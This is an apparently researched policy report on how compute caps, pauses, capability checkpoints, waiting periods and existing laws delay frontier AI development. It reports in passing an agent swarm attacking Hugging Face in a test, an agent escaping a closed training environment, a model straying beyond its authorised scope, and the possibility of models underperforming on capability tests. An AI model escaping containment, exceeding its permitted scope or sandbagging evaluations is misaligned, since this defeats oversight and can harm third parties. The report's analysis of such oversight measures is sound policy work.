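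The result for hardware is weaker than the result for operations because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure, including ten of the twelve that used the most operations. If those ten needed large clusters, which seems likely, a cap of eight H100s would have allowed fewer than half of the 36.

The catalogue also excludes post-training, which may be its most important gap. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity before post-training, which measures how well they predict text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI says it used little held-out text for the measurement, so the results may be somewhat misleading. But if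 he is right, Barnett's catalogue omits the methods that mattered most at a leading company between 2023 and late 2025. Those methods may have been cheaper to develop, since post-training used much less compute than pretraining for most of that time, though companies have since spent far more on it.

### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which capability grows only as fast as compute, seems to contradict Barnett. If half of these methods were within reach of a team with eight chips, it is unclear why slower growth in compute would slow progress so much.

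Discovering a method can take much less computing power than proving and using it. DeepSeek-R1, a model that uses the transformer design, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 100,000 times as many as the experiments that introduced the design. Checking a method can also take more computing power than discovering it. The original research on "fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² to test the idea for itself. A cap could therefore leave researchers with many good ideas but prevent them from legally building the models that would benefit most.

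In Whitfill and colleagues' model, larger training runs and better algorithms contribute almost equally to growth in the time horizon, so the delay depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Suppose a law halved the growth of all compute. If algorithmic progress also halved, as they assume, the delay in the earlier worked example would be 13.5 months. If researchers kept finding better algorithms at the old pace, the delay would be a little under five months. Even if algorithms kept improving at that pace, a law that froze the size of training runs would roughly halve the growth of the time horizon.

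Barnett's count cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, because it weights every innovation equally, whether it saves 2% of training costs or halves them. A cap on research compute would do little if most of the gain came from the half of the innovations that took the least compute to develop. If most of it came from the other half, Whitfill and colleagues would be closer to right. Barnett suggests measuring the gain from each method and interviewing researchers about how much compute they used for each published experiment.

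The most useful evidence would come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues explain that an input becomes a bottleneck when other inputs can't easily replace it. If a team with a fixed supply of chips doesn't make faster progress when it gains more researchers or better AI assistants, compute for experiments is the bottleneck, and a cap on it would slow research. Companies that ration chips between teams probably have data on this but have not published it. An outside evaluator with employee-like access could ask for it.

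### Proposals to cap compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for limiting research compute. It would apply inside the United States. The simplest version is a pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A longer-lasting version would require them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. The group assumes the remaining 5% would go to improving capabilities. Its other options are to let companies use only older models for AI research, or to set a ceiling on the risk each company may create.

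Companies could get around a cap by generating training data before it took effect, or by having a customer generate data and sell it back to them. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also improves capabilities. The group would make companies publish the code and results from the share of computing power set aside for safety research, so that rivals would also benefit from any capability work hidden there. That share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% only if the arrangement produced more safety than capability.

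*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the square-root equation described earlier to this proposal. Under that equation, halving a company's research compute cuts its pace by about 30%. Gan's frontier needs 18 months at full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research. With a 5% share, it needs about 33 months, a delay of 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which reduces the delay to about ten months. Both delays depend on Gan's illustrative parameters.

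The AI Futures Project's headline figure for domestic limits, "at most a year or so", comes from a different calculation. The group estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones, but would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped, because they depend partly on copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore hold back for about a year before losing its lead. The group says that an international agreement could allow a delay of years and potentially decades, but warns that unused compute could build up and allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

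The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, makes a more conditional proposal. Companies would move resources out of risky automated research only after crossing a stated threshold, and would use them to spread existing AI more widely or to make further AI research safer.

MIRI wants a much stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Existing models could stay in use, but the treaty would ban new runs as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-R1.

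A ban on large runs would not stop the research, though. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue took fewer than 4 × 10²³ operations in total, so a ban at 10²⁴ would not have blocked any of the original experiments. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers under the cap could match DeepSeek-R1 in about 15 months. Scher and colleagues recognise that capabilities could keep improving in this way, so their treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as records of chip use. This is far more intrusive than counting chips, since a researcher can work out an idea on a laptop or a whiteboard.

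Older proposals tried to address the same problem by moving the cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability constant. After four years the limit would be about 80 times lower and would apply to many more ordinary uses of computing.

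Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are also based on how far behind the next competitor is, not on a model of how compute affects research. Scher and colleagues suggest that a global halt could last decades, which is how long they think safety research may need. They say their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that the political will for it does not exist.

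### The case for limiting capability instead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that developers can build it safely. Rather than cap compute, he would block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI, a technology news site. A qualified agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values.

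Amodei does accept compute as a way to decide which models a law should cover. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) reports that in June he proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. Any cap would apply to his company, so he has an interest in the answer, but the steady improvement in algorithms supports his position. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, argued similarly that even an imperfect measure of capability is better for pacing than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

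A cap on compute still has practical advantages over rules based on a model's capabilities or safety. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Companies could also try to make their models underperform on capability tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Deciding whether safety has improved enough to permit the next model takes judgement, which gives companies more room to lobby and officials more room to punish a company they dislike.

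Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, independent testers would track capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the government would tighten or relax limits on research compute according to the results. The group admits that most of the delay from limits set as a constant share of compute would come at fairly low capability levels, when it thinks a slowdown is least useful.

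## How much time do pauses, checkpoints and waiting periods buy?

Limits on compute slow research for as long as they last, while pauses, checkpoints and waiting periods delay particular work. In a pause, a developer stops work such as training and resumes it later. A checkpoint is a capability level that a developer may pass only after showing that its model has specified safety properties, so the delay lasts as long as that takes. A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to develop more capable successors.

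OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work in 2026, and by the end of November both were asking for rules that would bind everyone.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI slowed its model development in August. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, this had become urgent partly because a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test in July. There was also early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety framework. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

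In September an agent escaped OpenAI's closed training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company then paused training and testing of its most capable models without setting an end date. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

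On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay would be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

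Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Safety research is exempt.

| Step | What stopped | Length | Date it affects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Development |
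| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident of its safeguards | Development |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Release |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Development |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse | Release |
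| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | Development |

No law required any of these steps, and the companies presented them all as their own decisions. OpenAI was under more outside pressure than Anthropic. Its pauses followed security failures, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack earlier in September. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay, but it announced the delay in an essay about what laws Congress should pass, twelve days after a report commissioned by California's governor recommended state powers over AI development.

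The federal government had asked for much less. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), an executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review, which the White House shelved after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Either version would have affected the release of models but not their development.

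### Did the frontier slow down?

No published measure shows a dip in the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's perplexity scores improved faster in 2026 than before. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models are now entering the 0.68 to 0.70 range. OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation.

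Mowshowitz points out that the curve includes a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. OpenAI therefore had at least two models beyond GPT-6.1 by late November, so shelving that release delayed a product without stopping development.

Perplexity can't show the effect of OpenAI's August pause because it measures pretraining, and the pause was in reinforcement learning, which comes later. METR's benchmark index for Anthropic does reflect post-training, but METR made its assessment in October, before Anthropic's delay.

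Delays this short would be hard to see on any measure. If the time horizon doubles every four months, losing two full weeks leaves a company's horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been, and losing six weeks leaves it about 21% shorter. METR's tasks are already near the limit of what they can measure, so they probably wouldn't show either difference.

A delay at one company also delays the frontier by no more than that company's lead, since a rival can reach the same capability in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan news site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is therefore a large sacrifice for Anthropic, but a delay by one company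 alone does little to change when somebody builds transformative AI.

### How far voluntary promises go

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, once committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

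Companies lose the most by pausing in that situation, which is also the usual one because the leading companies are so close together. The change is therefore strong evidence against relying on open-ended promises. Nine months later the company delayed its next model anyway, which suggests that companies will accept delays when they can choose how much they lose. But outsiders can't plan around a delay that the company may shorten.

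Some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if OpenAI carried on, according to a *New York Times* essay quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Amodei rejected the idea. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

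According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

### Proposals to make delay compulsory

In September, Amodei (2026) defined pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so, without halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are worth studying, and he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

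His plan had three steps. Companies would give evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could commit to only the first step on its own.

In November Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a legal waiting period during which a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. For pacing, he wants the capability thresholds described earlier, which work as checkpoints.

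Amodei says a line has to be drawn because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and no one proposes banning that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period allows the ordinary uses but requires people to be involved again each time a stronger model appears.

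On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president. They want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would limit even well-behaved systems because they think a perfectly aligned one could still slip beyond human control.

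OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. The conditions for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can still tell what a model is doing. A few days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had suggested one such condition, a replacement for today's method of checking a model's written reasoning. But, as Constantin notes, the statement specifies no value for the first threshold, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Without a threshold value or a standard of proof, nobody can estimate how long a developer would have to wait.

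California may act sooner than Congress. The report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, published on November 18, recommends giving the state authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns when catastrophe is imminent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working with the legislature in January to implement it. Hashim and colleagues think such a law could pass early in 2027.

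In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 that would set a federal minimum for AI law and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The July version, H.R. 9925, already included some of what a checkpoint would need. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, it would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent. It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors to judge whether their safety frameworks kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when they used models internally.

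Unlike an assessment like this, Amodei's waiting period has a fixed length, so it is the easiest of these proposals to turn into an estimate of delay.

### What a 90-day wait would cost

A company doesn't stop research during a waiting period. Its staff keep working with the older model, so the loss depends on how much better the new one would have been. Suppose research runs at a speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one, both measured against research without AI. A wait of W days then sets the company back by

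loss = W × (1 − v₁/v₂)

days of work at the faster speed. If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast and the new one 2.0 times, a 90-day wait costs 9 days. The company completes 162 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 180, and the missing 18 days' worth takes 9 days to make up. If the speeds are 2 and 3, the wait costs 30 days.

| Waiting period | Speeds of 1.8 and 2.0 | Speeds of 2 and 3 |
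|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 30 days |

The 90-day rule slows progress more when the jump between models is larger, which is useful in a rule meant to slow development. It has almost no effect while AI adds little from one model to the next, but would have a much larger effect if each model greatly accelerated work on the next.

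Losses also add up across models. Suppose a company produces a better model every three months for a year and a half. With a 90-day wait for each, it would work one model behind throughout, and the six waits would set it back 54 to 180 days in total, based on the figures above.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides a rough check on the simpler calculation. It keeps the frontier equation and 18-month path of Gan's earlier papers, and one of its rules makes researchers use models that are a fixed number of months old. Gan finds that a 21-month lag delays the end of the path by a year. Putting a three-month lag into the same equation gives a delay of about three and a half months, near the middle of the simpler calculation's range.

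These estimates assume that the company would otherwise have used the new model immediately. If safety tests before internal use already take three weeks, a 14-day wait that runs alongside them adds no delay. But a company that finishes a model just as a big research project begins could lose more time than the formula implies.

The time gained also depends on the details of the rule. Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might release improvements internally in steps too small to count as significant. Anthropic's own clock starts when it finishes training a model, which leaves open what researchers may do with a partly trained version. A regulator would need records of which model did which work, and a company where AI writes most of the code would have to keep many of them.

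A 90-day wait gives people 90 days to study each new model before it helps to design the next, and delays progress by perhaps 9 to 30 days. The study time matters more than the delay if the purpose is to catch a badly aligned model before it influences its successor. Waiting periods of this length won't postpone transformative AI by years.

### Catching up after a pause

A full pause can also delay transformative AI by less time than the pause lasts, because chips keep arriving. The computing power that accumulates unused during the pause, called a compute overhang, allows faster progress afterwards.

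In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months even when the laboratory stops research. A laboratory that stops for a year at the start of the path therefore has four times as much compute when it resumes, and under the square-root rule it works twice as fast as it would have at the start. It finishes at about month 23. Without the pause it would have finished at about month 18, so the year-long pause delays the end by about five months rather than twelve.

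Developers make up less of a later pause because less of the path remains to speed up. If the same one-year pause starts at month 15, it delays the end by about ten and a half months. The 2026 delays were much shorter. If Anthropic's six-week delay had been a complete halt to capability research at the start of Gan's path, the company would have made up about two-thirds of it and finished roughly two weeks late. The real delay applied to one pretraining run, and other research could continue.

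A regulator could prevent the catch-up by limiting research after the pause. After a year's wait, the laboratory needs only an eighth of its compute for research, instead of the usual half, to retrace its original path exactly 12 months late. Capping research at that share would keep the full year of delay and leave the other compute for safety work and customers. Without a cap, the laboratory later makes up more than half of the delay.

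All of this assumes that compute grows at the same rate during the pause. A laboratory that can't train or sell new models may earn less and attract less investment, and so have fewer chips when the pause ends. The five-month figure would be too low for a long pause that frightened investors, but about right for one that everybody expected to end.

### Early pauses and late ones

Gan mainly asks whether delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan models two sources of risk. Having an AI model of a given capability in the world adds risk every month. Moving to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk for each unit of capability gained.

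A pause keeps the laboratory at its current model for longer, but it also lets the laboratory pass through later levels faster, so it spends less time with the more dangerous models that come afterwards. Even if safety research during the pause achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the first model is fairly safe. Under the same assumption, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the laboratory's current model is dangerous by then.

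Early pauses look much better when laboratories use them for safety research. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 15% if the laboratory pauses for a year at the start, moves its capability research compute to safety and then follows its original path, because what researchers learn early protects every later model.

This advice can reverse if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If the productivity of safety research triples along the path and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause is about month nine. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Amodei's remark about 2023 goes further, since he believes that research on that year's models would have taught almost nothing.

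Gan's finding that an early pause helps even without any safety research depends on the assumption that each step is equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it. If rushed steps are more dangerous, because people have less time to test each model and notice problems, then racing to catch up could add more risk than the pause removed. Gan acknowledges this, and the same worry lies behind the AI Futures Project's warning about a collapsed international agreement.

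No one has measured how danger changes with speed. The assumption seems doubtful if the main danger is people losing track of what their systems are doing, which is the worry behind waiting periods. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, while Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

### Why checkpoints have no fixed length

Gan also models a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The laboratory may advance only as fast as its safety knowledge allows, so the rule resembles a series of checkpoints. The delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets the ceiling to cause a 12-month delay at the productivity assumed in the scenario. The delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

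A pause, by contrast, has a length known in advance but adds an uncertain amount of safety. Gan shows that legislators can guarantee both a maximum risk and a maximum delay only if safety research is productive enough. In the scenario, no policy can guarantee both if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value, even with the laboratory's best efforts. The rule that Gan constructs to guarantee both needs at least 69% of that value.

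A checkpoint could delay transformative AI by far more than a waiting period, or hardly at all. Under OpenAI's proposed first threshold, for example, the checkpoint causes no delay if researchers find a good replacement for reading a model's written reasoning before models reach the limit. If they never find one, the limit becomes a ban unless the people in charge relax it.

### Too short, or written for the incumbents?

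Some critics consider the measures far too weak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After the November essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so 14-day waits, one per generation, would total 84 days.

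Even that figure is too high, because Häggström also assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If the older model keeps working, six waits would add between 8 and 28 days at the speeds used above. Häggström is right that 14 days does almost nothing to postpone superintelligence. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and says that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

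Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei wants a delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't impose it on Anthropic alone. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. People who disagree tend to think a lone pause would give the lead to a less careful company. The amount of time at stake depends on how far ahead the pausing company is. If its rivals are a few months behind, stopping alone would delay the frontier by a few months at most, unless it persuaded others to stop too.

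Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Unlike a temporary pause, a permanent ban has no end date after which developers could catch up, but its effect still depends on enforcement against everyone who might break it.

The opposite complaint is that large companies want rules because rules keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that frontier rules suit companies that can afford large legal teams, and that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The AI Daily Brief reports similar reactions to a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international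 effort to pace AI. Critics also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

The capture argument is weaker against a waiting period than against a checkpoint. A fixed wait applies to companies that have just built a frontier model, which are the incumbents, and enforcing a 90-day wait takes little discretion. A checkpoint requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the big companies will have the staff and connections to influence that judgement. Amodei's version of the wait has some of this problem, because an agency could extend it.

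The FRONTIER Act's July text aims to spare smaller companies by requiring the licensed assessors only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. The newsletter *Amuse on X* accepts this but argues that if the government licenses only a few assessors and each has a long queue, the queue will delay models as effectively as a ban would, without anyone having decided how long the delay should be. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check every year whether there are enough assessors.

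## Have laws already in force delayed AI models?

Most of the rules proposed in 2026 are not yet law, but data protection law has applied to AI companies for years and seems to have delayed some of their models in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all.

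### What held the models back

Those shares come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The researchers looked for the causes of 68 cases, so they seem to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attribute 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or a product that was not ready. If regulation explains the same share of cases in both markets, it held back about 9% of releases in the EU and 6% in the UK.

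The main obstacle was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and its close British equivalent, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more problems than text models. The two laws are similar, so their wording can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models.

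Meta had by far the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either market. Companies may have become better at complying as they turned from research to selling products, or regulators may have clarified the law.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GovAI reports one such wait for the EU, a 71-day delay to the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. EU developers could build the model into their own software from the same day as US developers.

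The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, and Figueiredo (2026) treated this as the main news in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The result is weaker than it sounds because the Act's rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) came into force in August 2025. The data cover only ten months of those rules, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

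### How reliable are the causes?

The researchers inferred the most likely reason for each delay from public sources, and their report has not been formally peer reviewed. Public explanations often come from the companies, which have an interest in blaming regulation. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. It still planned to release them in the UK. Meta also joined Ericsson and Spotify in a letter complaining that Europe was becoming less competitive, and GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* reports that no other big AI company signed it. Companies can withhold products to pressure regulators as well as to comply with them, and their public statements won't show which reason applies.

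Meta did face legal pressure, though. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the company tied another delay that June to GDPR compliance and scrutiny by the Irish Data Protection Commission.

Journalists can also blame the wrong law for a delay. The press linked a new ChatGPT feature's late release in the EU to the AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions, but the law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the ban applies only to workplaces and schools. In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it would release the feature across the EU.

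Some effects of regulation would not appear in this data. If a rule made a company postpone a launch everywhere, the delay would not create a gap between European and US release dates. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations give up on AI systems, lists legal worries among the reasons for never starting one, and the data leave out systems that were never built. The data also cover four of the richest developers, and a small company might find the same law harder to handle.

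*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, who wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. The study supports that advice but provides much less evidence about when companies build new capabilities.

### Do lost sales slow development?

The researchers measured each delay against a US release, so the models already existed and only their release was delayed. A late launch in Europe could still slow development if lost sales left the company with less money for chips.

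The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and prices fall. He says each week of delay therefore shortens the time they have to earn the money back.

As a rough calculation, suppose Europe provides a fifth of a company's revenue (an illustrative figure) and a model earns most of its money in six months. A 71-day delay across Europe would then cost about 8% of the model's revenue. If the company had 8% less compute as a result, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 25 days behind.

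The true effect is probably smaller. Customers can keep paying for a company's older models while they wait, investors may cover the shortfall, and companies released most models in Europe on time. No one appears to have measured how much revenue companies lost through these delays, or whether they bought fewer chips as a result.

Developers have even less reason to change their plans for a small market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that companies could avoid the UK, and that overly strict British rules might deny people there the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much.

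### What the frontier AI laws require

Other laws apply specifically to developers of the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the EU's rules with several American state laws and bills. All of them require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess what harm their models could do, and reduce the risks.

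| Law | Status | Other duties for a new model | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate the model and protect it from theft; under the Code, use outside evaluators, with some exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclose whether outside evaluators took part | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
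| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Disclose whether outside evaluators took part | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | Use outside evaluators | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |

The date for California comes from eTrade for all, an international e-commerce initiative, and the date for New York from WXXI News.

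The EU's rules cover far more models than the American ones. Their full set of duties applies to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and to smaller ones that the European AI Office designates. California and New York cover only models above 10²⁶ operations whose developers earned at least $500 million in the previous year. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. These counts rely on outside estimates, since companies seldom publish their models' training compute.

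None of the four laws requires a developer to get permission before it starts training. They do require it to say in its framework how much risk it will accept and how it will respond when a model exceeds that level. In principle, this could make a company hold back a model, but the company writes the framework itself and is expected to update it regularly. California's law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

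The laws also lack a way to halt a training run. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely if it passed certain risk thresholds, and would also have put duties on computing cluster operators. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and reports that European legislators never seriously considered one. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but by then the provider has already trained it.

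The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer release a model without an outside evaluation if it can't find a suitable expert, or if the model closely resembles one considered safe. Illinois has the strictest rule on outside evaluations, so a shortage of evaluators would delay releases there first.

Compliance with the EU's AI Act was still patchy when enforcement began. The Act requires companies to publish summaries of the data used to train their models, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that even some of the published summaries were hard to find. Since 20 were missing on the first day of enforcement, incomplete paperwork probably does not keep a model off the market for long, though regulators may become stricter.

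### What compliance costs

Compliance could slow development without any ban if it took up enough of the researchers' time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects estimates of compliance costs in other fields but gives none for the frontier AI laws. California put the initial cost of its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. Companies in the United States and Canada spend an estimated $61 billion a year on complying with financial crime laws, but that figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. HSBC put its own spending on these laws at $750 million to $800 million a year, though companies that pay for compliance also have an interest in high estimates.

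The average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on work related to regulation, according to a paper on companies in general. If a new AI law took that share of a laboratory's research time, progress would be 0.7% slower under Greenblatt's formula, which combines research labour and compute. That is a loss of less than three days a year. If the law took 10% of research time, the loss would be about three weeks a year. Frontier companies can also hire lawyers and auditors to do much of this work, which would cost money but take little research time.

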